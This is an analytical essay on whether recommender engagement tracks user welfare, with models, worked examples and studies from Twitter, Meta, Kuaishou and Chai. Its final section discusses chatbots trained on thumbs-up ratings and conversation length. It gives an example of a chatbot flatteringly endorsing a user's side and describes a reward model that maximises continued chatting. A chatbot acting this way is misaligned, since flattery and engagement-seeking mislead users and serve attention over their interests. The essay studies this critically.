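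Concern about image is harder to rule out. Researchers could see the time limits people set, even if friends couldn't, so people may have set them partly to look sensible. It seems unlikely, though, that many would put up with blocked apps for 12 weeks just for that. Surveys of values are more exposed to this problem because answering them requires no such sacrifice. A platform could test the answers by letting users choose privately, the night before, between feeds for the next day, with a small fee for switching. If people who say they want a calmer feed won't pay ten cents for one, that would support those who trust behaviour over survey answers.

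I think the charge of paternalism is mostly mistaken. Nobody overrules a person who sets their own limit, and ignoring that limit would also take sides, by favouring what the person wants at midnight over what they wanted when they set it. But the charge does apply to a company that acts on averages. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If a platform cut everyone's time by 31%, it would take away many hours that people fully endorse.

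People can also be wrong about what would be good for them, even when they have thought about it. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) ran a six-week experiment with 664 people and hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group. That group's symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. Their loneliness rose too, perhaps because some of the hidden posts came from people they knew. Many of us would choose a feed without insults if offered one, and would not expect it to make us lonelier.

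## When does raising engagement make users worse off?

Even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can harm them if it judges their welfare by how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to show how in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have eaten them without thinking and now hope that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

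### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a person watches the items in a feed one after another, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item that has just played. If it likes the item, the person automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the person there. The model measures welfare by the forward-looking self's standards.

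| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $v$ | Average value of an item while the forward-looking self still wants more |
| $W$ | Value of what the person could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes |
| $q$ (span) | Chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more |
| $p$ (moreishness) | Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self |

A session has two parts. In the first, the forward-looking self still wants more. The person always consumes one item, and then returns to the start of this part with probability $q$. The expected number of items $L$ is therefore $1 + qL$, so $L = 1/(1-q)$. With each item, the person gains $v$ and gives up $W$.

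In the second part, the forward-looking self has had enough but can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. With probability $p$ there is one more item, and then the same chance of another. The expected number of extra items $E$ is therefore $p(1+E)$, which gives $E = p/(1-p)$. These items are worth nothing to the forward-looking self, and each still costs $W$. Adding the two parts gives

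$$\text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{expected welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the second expression is negative, the person stays away, and both length and welfare are zero.

Now set $W = 1$ and $v = 1.5$, and compare two ways of lengthening a session:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Expected items | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
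| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Longer span | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Both changes make the average session 20% longer, but the first lowers welfare by 40% and the second raises it by 20%. A company that looks only at average session length can't tell them apart.

More detailed statistics would help a little in this example, because session lengths vary more in the third feed than in the second, but they don't help in general. Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. For example, two feeds with $v = 4$, one with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$ and the other with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, have the same distribution of session lengths, but the first gives a welfare of 14 and the second only 2.

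### Why the longest sessions are worth nothing

Suppose that the company can change only $p$. Every increase adds items to the second part of the session, where each one lowers welfare by $W$ and brings no benefit, so sessions get longer and welfare falls. While welfare is above zero, the person keeps coming, and the company can lengthen sessions by raising $p$ a little more. If welfare would be below zero, the person stays away. Sessions are therefore longest when welfare is exactly zero.

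With the original feed, that point is $p = 5/7$, or about 0.71, where the average session has 7.5 items. At 0.72 the person never opens the app again. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, much as real people sometimes delete accounts they had used heavily.

In a large population the change would be less sudden, because people with better things to do leave first. For example, if one user has $W = 1$ and another has $W = 1.2$, both find the feed worth visiting at $p = 0.5$, and their sessions average 6 items. If the company raises $p$ to 0.65, the second user leaves and the first user's sessions lengthen to about 6.9 items, so average session length rises even though the number of users has halved. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend watching how many people visit as well as how long they stay.

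Real platforms still seem to benefit the average user. In 2026, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems with social media cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the benefit Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can overuse a platform and still be better off with it than without it, but a benefit on average doesn't mean that every user benefits. In the survey behind these figures, 19% of people felt that their smartphone made their life worse.

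### When moreish content is also better

The forward-looking self often also values what hooks the impulsive self. Good jokes may make a science video both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile. Suppose that $v$ rises with $p$, so that $v = 1.5 + p$, while $q$ stays at 0.8 and $W$ at 1.

| $p$ | Expected items if the person visits | Welfare if $v$ stays at 1.5 | Welfare if $v = 1.5 + p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
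| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | Stays away | 2.5 |
| 0.87 | 11.7 | Stays away | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | None | Stays away | Stays away |

In the last column, engagement and welfare rise together until $p$ reaches about 0.55. Beyond that, sessions get longer while welfare falls. At $p = 0.8$, the person watches nearly twice as much as at the start but is no better off. The company has no reason to stop there, because engagement keeps rising until welfare reaches zero, just as it did when only $p$ could change.

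How reliably engagement indicates welfare depends on how quickly value rises with moreishness, $p$. If $v = v_0 + ap$, a small increase in $p$ from zero adds value at a rate of $a/(1-q)$ but also reduces welfare at a rate of $W$. The increase makes users better off only if $a$ is greater than $W(1-q)$, which is 0.2 here. If $a$ is smaller, raising $p$ from zero increases engagement but lowers welfare.

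### Conditions that make engagement a safe guide

In this model, the most engaging content can differ from the best content in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can combine a longer span with a lower value per item. The second way doesn't involve the impulsive self. Suppose one repair channel explains a dripping tap in short, clear videos ($v = 2$, $q = 0.5$), while another spreads the same advice over a long series ($v = 1.1$, $q = 0.9$). With $p = 0$ for both, a viewer watches 2 videos on the first channel, for a welfare of 2, and 10 videos on the second, for a welfare of 1.

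Engagement is therefore a fairly safe guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if $p$ is never above $a$, and every $v$ is within $b$ of some typical value $v_0$, then choosing the most engaging content costs the user at most

$$2bT + \frac{a(v_0 + b)}{1-a},$$

where $T$ is the expected session length with the best content. For $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.02$, $v_0 = 1.5$ and $T = 5$, the loss is at most 0.28, compared with a welfare of about 2.5. The trouble is that a company can't read $p$ or $v$ from its logs, so it can't easily check whether it meets these conditions.

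A platform can get some clues about whether people are watching on impulse by changing its design. Turning on autoplay gives users fewer chances to consider whether to leave. If this lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip probably creates a stronger impulse to keep watching. Suggesting a break gives users another chance to consider leaving, and if many leave as soon as they see the suggestion, they were probably watching on impulse.

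Breaks don't help everyone, though. In the model, a break is an item that hooks nobody, has no value and leaves people wanting as much as before ($p = 0$, $v = 0$, $q = 1$), and a mixed feed's $p$, $v$ and $q$ are weighted averages of its items' values. Suppose a feed has $v = 3$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$. Replacing a tenth of its items with breaks cuts the average session from 14 items to 9.8 and raises welfare from 1 to 5.2. If $p$ were 0.5, the same breaks would lower welfare from 9 to 8.6, because they would mostly interrupt people who wanted to be there.

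Offering more choices also raises the chance that something hooks the user's impulsive self. If a page shows ten thumbnails and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. But more choice makes it easier to find something good, so the best number for the user is usually above one but below the number that maximises engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions, because people who fear getting hooked become choosier about staying.

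### Whose preferences count?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. The results depend on this value judgment. If the pleasure of each extra item also counted towards welfare, with a value of $c$, the second part of the session would reduce welfare by only $(W-c)\,p/(1-p)$. If $c$ were greater than $W$, making the feed more moreish would make the person better off. The model therefore can't show whether a nurse who relaxes with silly videos for longer than planned is worse off unless we assume that the plan takes priority over the pleasure.

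The result also depends on what the person would otherwise do. The moreish feed with $p = 0.5$ has a welfare of 1.5 when the alternative is worth 1 per item, but 6 when the alternative is worth only 0.25. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) contrasts a person who would otherwise scroll through bad news with a student who is putting off revising for an exam. A platform could help the person avoid the bad news by being tempting enough to keep them, and could help the student by recommending nothing tempting, or nothing at all.

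Their model concerns which item people choose rather than how long they stay, and the alternatives can also be tempting. Recommending only the most worthwhile items can therefore fail, because people may choose something worse elsewhere. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

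### Do people foresee their own lapses?

Welfare never falls below zero in the model because people know how long they are likely to stay and avoid the app if it isn't worth it. Allcott and colleagues tested this foresight by asking people to predict their use of social media and similar apps. The control group underestimated their use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%, even though the researchers had reminded them of their recent use. An error of that size makes only a modest difference in the model, where someone who expects to watch 7.5 items per session and just break even will actually watch about 7.8, for a welfare of about −0.3. But people without reminders may predict less well, and some may be much further off than the average.

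People may also foresee a problem without acting on it. Allcott and colleagues told some participants three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut their app use. Participants accurately predicted that using the apps less now would make it easier to use them less later, which gave them a reason to start cutting down straight away. They did so by only 12% as much as the economic model implied for people who take their habits fully into account.

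People can open an app on an urge or out of habit, so their forward-looking self may not control whether they visit. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* cites a field study of One Sec, a tool that makes people pause for a breath before an app opens. Participants used Instagram significantly less and felt more in control. A delay could also put off people with good reasons to visit, but participants reported little frustration. If many visits begin on impulse, people may keep returning to a feed that their forward-looking self would avoid.

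### Feeds and people that change

The model draws each item independently from the same pool, so the tenth item is as likely to keep someone going as the first. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is reasonable when a session uses up only a small part of a large pool. They also examine a version in which value declines gradually instead of stopping abruptly, and people behave similarly. But a recommender that learns during a session may find increasingly moreish items. The second part would then last longer than $p/(1-p)$ suggests and be harder to predict.

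People can also try to teach the recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to start an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to continue. Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but listens to it for only 4 minutes at a time and to a favourite singer for 10. For recommending calm music to produce more listening time on average, they have to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time. Each time they refuse, they give up something they like now for better recommendations later, so only people who look far enough ahead will do it. Shirali proves that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show lack of interest, makes teaching the recommender much easier.

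### Can return visits separate the two selves?

The time between sessions might separate value from impulse if time within a session can't, but neither of the following approaches makes that distinction. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) turns absence time, the gap between visits, into a reward for the recommender. The reward can be one divided by the gap, so a return after an hour counts 24 times as much as a return after a day. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest decides what to reward by comparing how soon people come back after longer and shorter sessions. It then rewards recommendations that lead to deeper sessions.

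Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate them by how long a session's influence lasts. They assume that a moreish session makes another visit more likely for a short while, whereas a valuable one has a smaller effect at first that lasts longer. The rate at which a person visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ a_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + a_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right],$$

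where $\mu$ is the rate without any influence from earlier visits and the sum runs over past visits at times $t'$. The number of further visits that a session directly triggers is $a_1$ through impulse and $a_2$ through value, on average. Both depend on what the session contained. The $\beta$s say how quickly each influence fades, with $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$.

For example, let $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ per day, with both $a$s equal to 0.25. Just after a session, impulse adds 1 to the visiting rate and value adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds only 0.02 and value adds 0.09. If gossip brings someone back within hours but has no effect the next day, while science videos still do, the method will classify the gossip as moreish and the science videos as valuable.

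Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method recovers both influences if they fade at different speeds and the sessions are varied enough. The proof also assumes that the timing of a person's earlier visits does not affect what the feed shows. Real recommenders often violate this assumption because they learn from earlier visits.

The only tests so far used data that the researchers simulated with their own model. Ranking items by estimated value gave simulated users the highest value possible. Ranking by value and moreishness combined, as a stand-in for engagement, gave them about half as much, even when value and moreishness conflicted only slightly. The method could not tell the influence of value from that of moreishness when both faded at the same speed. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions from a single simulated user. A real person who visited ten times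 a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data, though a platform could pool data from people who behave alike.

A bigger problem is that the method separates fast influences from slow ones, and the link between slow influences and value is only an assumption. Habits can be slow influences too. Six weeks after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to use social media less, those people still used it 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If past use can affect later use for that long, the method could count a habit as value. It could also miss the value of a video that helps a viewer fix a tap so well that they have no reason to return.

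Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addiction and hasn't been tested on real users. They still expect return visits to reflect what users value more often than clicks or viewing time do, citing evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful. That is plausible on average, but it doesn't show that the method can separate the two selves in any particular person. A platform could test this by asking people a week later whether the sessions the method scored as valuable were worth their time.

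## How can a recommender measure value separately from engagement?

A platform can ask some people whether their sessions were worth the time, but it ranks far more videos than it can ask about. It can instead choose one behaviour as a trustworthy sign of value and use it to infer what other behaviours mean. It can also survey a small sample of users and predict everyone else's answers.

### Value as a hidden variable

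In 2021, Milli and colleagues tried to infer from users' behaviour whether they valued Twitter's notifications about tweets they might like. They treated value as a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. They drew a causal graph with arrows from $V$ to behaviours such as clicking, replying and retweeting, because people are more likely to do these things with something they value. Other arrows connect the behaviours to each other, since people have to open a tweet before they can reply to it.

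The graph alone can't separate value from other things that make people click, such as anger. So Milli and colleagues also needed an anchor, a behaviour whose link to value they assumed rather than estimated. They chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified case shows how the anchor gives weights to the other behaviours. Suppose people value half of their notifications and pressing the button depends only on value. If they press it on 1% of all notifications, they must press it on 2% of the ones they don't value. If they press it on only 0.1% of those they retweet, then 0.1/2 = 5% of the retweeted notifications are ones they don't value, and 95% are ones they do. In general,

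$$P(V=1 \mid \text{behaviour}) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{button} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{button} \mid V=0)}.$$

With this method, nobody has to decide how many clicks a retweet is worth. But when Milli and colleagues fitted a graph this simple to three days of data from millions of users, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked was −1.19, which is impossible. The formula gives that result only if people pressed the button to reject a notification more than four times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications overall. They were probably clicking to see what the tweet was before rejecting it.

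The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given each behaviour, under three graphs. The starting probability is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Value is the only link | Adds required steps | Also adds clicking or opening before pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
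| Marking as a favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The last column looks sensible, but the weight it gives a click depends on a further assumption. Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people click on 10% of the random notifications and 14% of the chosen ones. They must then click on 18% of the ones they value, because the average of 18% and 10% is 14%. The probability that they value a chosen notification they clicked on is therefore 18/28, or about 0.64. Milli and colleagues warn that if the algorithm had been choosing notifications to attract clicks, this method would make clicks look valuable whether or not they were.

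They evaluated the model by checking whether its estimates came out in a plausible order. They reported no engagement figures because, they reasoned, engagement can't test a measure that should differ from it. They also didn't compare the estimates with users' survey answers, though they recommend this as a further check. Because they had revised the graph after earlier versions gave implausible results, the plausible order is fairly weak evidence that the final version measures value.

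### What happens if the anchor is wrong

Some errors in the anchor change the estimates but not their order. Suppose a fifth of the presses are on notifications that people value, perhaps because they pressed by accident. In the simplified case, the estimates would move towards 0.5. A behaviour with a true probability of 0.9 would get an estimate of 0.74, and one with 0.6 would get 0.56.

A more serious problem arises if people press "See less often" less on things that hook them. A viewer is unlikely to press it in the middle of a funny video, even if they regret the evening the next morning. The model would then treat long viewing as a sign of value, and more data would not correct the error. The estimate of 0.99 for staying on a tweet for 20 seconds may be an example, since people also stare at tweets that infuriate them.

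With this anchor, "value" roughly means that the user would not ask to see less of an item at that moment. If the anchor were instead a button for reporting regret about yesterday's session, the same behaviours would get different weights. But few people use such buttons. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes settings and controls as the most robust evidence of long-term value where they exist, but notes that typically only a fraction of users adopt them.

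### Training on survey answers

Surveys can reach people who would never press a button. Platforms that use them for ranking generally work as follows:

1. They show a short question to a random sample of people after or during a video.
2. They train a model to predict the answers from information they have about everyone, such as the topic of the video and the user's past behaviour.
3. They use the predicted answers, along with predicted clicks and viewing time, to rank videos for all users.

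Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Facebook's short videos. Users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and the model learns to predict whether the rating is high. When the model predicts a match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules. Its overall accuracy is 71.5%, compared with 59.5%. These figures and the share of real matches each method found imply that about 39% of ratings counted as a match, so always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules.

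Some platforms add the prediction directly to the ranking score. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, describe another system from Meta, which predicts the probability $p$ that a user would say they were likely to return for more posts like this one:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38 \le p \le 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \end{cases}$$

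For example, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a video with $p = 0.8$ gains 0.05, one with $p = 0.5$ keeps its score, and one with $p = 0.18$ loses 0.1. Leaving mid-range predictions unadjusted keeps uncertain predictions from changing the order.

### A questionnaire on a video app

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to use survey answers. Nearly all the researchers work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen. People can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without leaving the video. The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

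The app asks on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of people respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Mixed in with billions of clicks, the answers would have almost no influence on the model. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate branch of the model on them and reduce three errors together:

$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{survey}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{alignment}}.$$

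The first error grows when the main model ranks two videos in the opposite order from the user's behaviour. The survey error grows when the branch scores a video that people found unsatisfying above a satisfying one. For a single pair, this error is 0.31 if the satisfying video is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. Reducing the alignment error trains the main model to favour satisfying videos as strongly as the branch does. The app then ranks videos by the main model's score alone, without adding a predicted answer.

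Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app, using 5.1% of the traffic:

| Change compared with the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Viewing time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

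People gave slightly better answers and also watched slightly more. Training on satisfaction evidently doesn't have to reduce engagement, but this test can't show whether people approved of the extra time, because the question covers only one video at a time. Citing the theory of experienced utility, Li and colleagues designed the question to capture immediate experience, so it measures something much closer to pleasure than to considered approval.

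### Is agreement with behaviour a good sign?

To check the questionnaire, Li and colleagues compared each user's behavior on the video they rated with that user's average behavior. People who answered "Satisfied" were more active than usual on that video, and those who answered "Dissatisfied" were less active. Li and colleagues call this a strong correlation and conclude that the questionnaire has good convergent validity.

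The result suggests that people weren't tapping at random, but a clear difference between averages can occur even when the correlation is weak. The company used the questionnaire because behaviour is a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction, and if the answers agreed with behaviour perfectly, there would be no need to ask.

Suppose the app surveys 1,000 views:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
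| Watched to the end | 400 | 100 |
| Left early | 100 | 400 |

Finishing a video and being satisfied correlate strongly here, at 0.6, but the questionnaire adds information only in the 200 cases where the two disagree. Some people may have sat through a dull video to see how it ended, and others may have left early because they had already learned which washer to buy. The answers in these cases are probably measuring satisfaction if they predict something else, such as which videos people choose to keep a week later, but they may be mistakes if they predict nothing.

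The Kuaishou survey also leaves out many of the views most useful for this check, because people who swipe away within a few seconds usually don't see the question. Bakhshi and colleagues instead showed their questions at random, including after videos people skipped.

In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a follow-up by mostly the same researchers, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be less certain about a video when behaviours conflicted, for example when it ranked high for viewing time but low for likes. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the average behavioural ranking and the ranking from the questionnaire. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since an average of conflicting rankings will differ from any clear answer. Still, the result suggests that a company that can run only a few surveys should use them on videos where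 behaviours conflict.

Shao and colleagues gave such cases more weight in training, and the resulting rankings matched stored questionnaire answers better than the earlier system's did. They then ran an online test in which they measured "user satisfaction" by retention, time in the app, viewing and actions such as likes. All of these rose, but the published results include no questionnaire answers from the test, so we don't know whether people were more satisfied.

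### A table of two constructs and two methods

Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. In one of their examples, a test of social intelligence from the 1930s, the parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with parts of a general test of mental alertness at .29 to .48. There was therefore little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

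To detect such problems, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods. A video app could measure enjoyment and considered approval like this:

- Enjoyment by survey (ES): how pleasant people say a session was, straight afterwards.
- Approval by survey (AS): whether people say the next day that it was a good use of time.
- Enjoyment by behaviour (EB): how often people replay videos from the session.
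- Approval by behaviour (AB): how many of the session's channels people keep when they choose the next day's feed in advance.

The correlations below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | ES | AS | EB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | (.85) | | | |
| AS | .55 | (.80) | | |
| EB | **.45** | .20 | (.75) | |
| AB | .15 | **.40** | .35 | (.70) |

The figures in bold are correlations between two ways of measuring the same construct. At .45 and .40, they are well above zero, so there is some convergent validity. They are also higher than .20 and .15, the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method. People who replay videos tend to say they enjoyed themselves, but replaying is much more weakly correlated with whether they approve the next day.

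The bold figures should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. The two behaviours correlate at .35, which is lower than either bold figure, but the two survey answers correlate at .55, which is higher than both. Some people may give high ratings to everything, so the company shouldn't assume that its two survey questions measure fully separate things. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the correlations among constructs follow the same pattern whichever method is used, but this requires at least three constructs.

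Now suppose the company had used viewing time for EB and return visits for AB. The bold figures might still be .45 and .40, but viewing time might also correlate with approval at .43, return visits with enjoyment at .44, and the two behaviours with each other at .70. Both behaviours would then seem to measure much the same thing, perhaps how much people use the app. Someone who saw only the .45 between enjoyment and viewing time, which is the kind of evidence Li and colleagues offer, couldn't tell this case from the one in the first table.

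Unreliable measures also lower the correlations, which can make constructs look more separate than they are. Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's approach by using correlations between the hidden variables themselves, which can account for the measures' unreliability.

### What happened when platforms ranked by more than engagement

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence and leaked documents with reports from a workshop that included staff from seven platforms. It finds that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

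But adding measures of quality can keep people for longer still, often after an initial loss:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from a random group's ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

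Facebook's result is more informative because the experiment ran for so long. A company that ran the usual test of one or two weeks would have concluded that the quality measures, which mostly penalised clickbait and pages full of adverts, were reducing users' attention. However, each post in these experiments has the same quality score for every user, so they don't show that ranking by individual users' survey answers works too.

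Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. One platform reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically only about 0.2, which means the predictions explained about 4% of the variation in answers.

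Meta has since published results from a 14-day experiment, in which Bakhshi and colleagues found that adding their survey prediction raised sessions per user by 0.03% (±0.026) and cut negative feedback by about 1.5% overall. Meta reports larger changes for the system that predicts interest. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. *USM* (2024) describes another platform's survey model, which corrects for bias in who answers. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

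None of these newer results shows the early loss that YouTube saw. Predicted survey answers may conflict with engagement less than quality scores do, or companies may be less likely to launch and publish changes that reduce engagement. Two weeks is also too short to measure retention over a year. Surveys about the whole platform might detect a broader benefit, but most ranking changes affect the answers too little to measure. Even Facebook's large shift towards "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

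### Who answers, when and to what question

A survey sent to a random sample of users can still give a biased result, because satisfied and dissatisfied people may respond at different rates. Suppose an app surveys 10,000 people, half of whom are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied people respond but only 1% of the dissatisfied. The app gets 150 positive answers and 50 negative ones, which suggests that 75% of people are satisfied. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, addresses this problem for recommenders.

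The usual remedy is to weight each answer by one divided by that person's chance of responding. This works perfectly in the example, because 150/0.03 and 50/0.01 are both 5,000. But the app has to estimate these chances, and it can use only what it can observe. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, time on the platform and activity. If two people are alike in all these ways but the annoyed one ignores the survey, the weights can't correct for the missing answer.

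*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that experiments still have non-response bias when answers are optional, and proposes ways to adjust for differences in response between test groups. If a new ranking lowers the response rate among dissatisfied people from 1% to 0.8%, the app in the example gets 40 negative answers instead of 50. Measured satisfaction then rises from 75% to 79%, although nobody is happier.

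The timing of a survey question affects what the answers measure. During a video, people can't yet know how they will feel about the session the next day, but by then they may have forgotten most of the videos. A platform that cares about both pleasure in the moment and later approval therefore needs to ask at both times.

Wording also affects survey answers. Participants in the workshop said that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They also found that most ratings on a five-point scale are 4 or 5, which is probably why YouTube has offered mostly flattering options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

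Choosing survey questions by how well they predict retention has a similar risk. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions as predictors of whether people would come back the next day. Asking how likely people were to return for similar posts raised prediction accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth their time, the closest of the three to considered approval, left it at 78%. A company that kept only the question about returning could predict return visits well, but someone who can't stop checking the app could truthfully answer "very likely" every time.

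## What do chatbots learn from users' ratings and continued use?

A chatbot company can use feedback to change what its chatbot writes, while a video app can only use the same kinds of feedback to rank existing videos. A mistake about what the feedback measures can therefore affect the chatbot's answers themselves.

Developers start with a language model, which has learned from a huge amount of writing to predict text. They have it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, called the reward, usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict the ratings, as video apps do with survey answers.

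| Feedback | What earns a higher reward | Nearest construct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Answers like those that users approved | Hedonic satisfaction, mixed with apparent task success | Whether the answer worked |
| Choice between two answers | Answers like the one the user picked | Apparent task success, mixed with pleasure | Faults that both answers share |
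| Conversation length | Answers after which the user kept writing | Attention | Whether the user was still waiting for a proper answer |
| Retention | Answers or versions that bring users back on later days | None reliably; considered approval at best | Habit, urges and lock-in |

For choices between two answers, developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that

$$P(\text{user picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

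A preference model learns scores for answers that fit people's actual choices as closely as possible, whatever their reasons were. If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should choose it about 73% of the time.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to walk out of his sister's birthday dinner. It replies that he was setting a healthy boundary, and he presses thumbs-up. The rating records his approval before he has reflected or heard his sister's side, either of which might change his mind. Asking him to choose between two answers would not solve this problem if both took his side. Retention is measured later, when he may know how the advice turned out, but he might also return to hear again that he was right.

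### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to use such signals. They worked on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model to predict whether the user would keep writing after a reply. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, so in a conversation with ten replies, only the first eight counted. For each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

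This label would work badly for an assistant. If a chatbot told the tap owner exactly which washer to buy, and the owner thanked it and left, the most useful reply of the conversation would count as a failure. The label makes more sense on Chai, where people come for the conversation, but even there it was not the best way to bring them back. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users:

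| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
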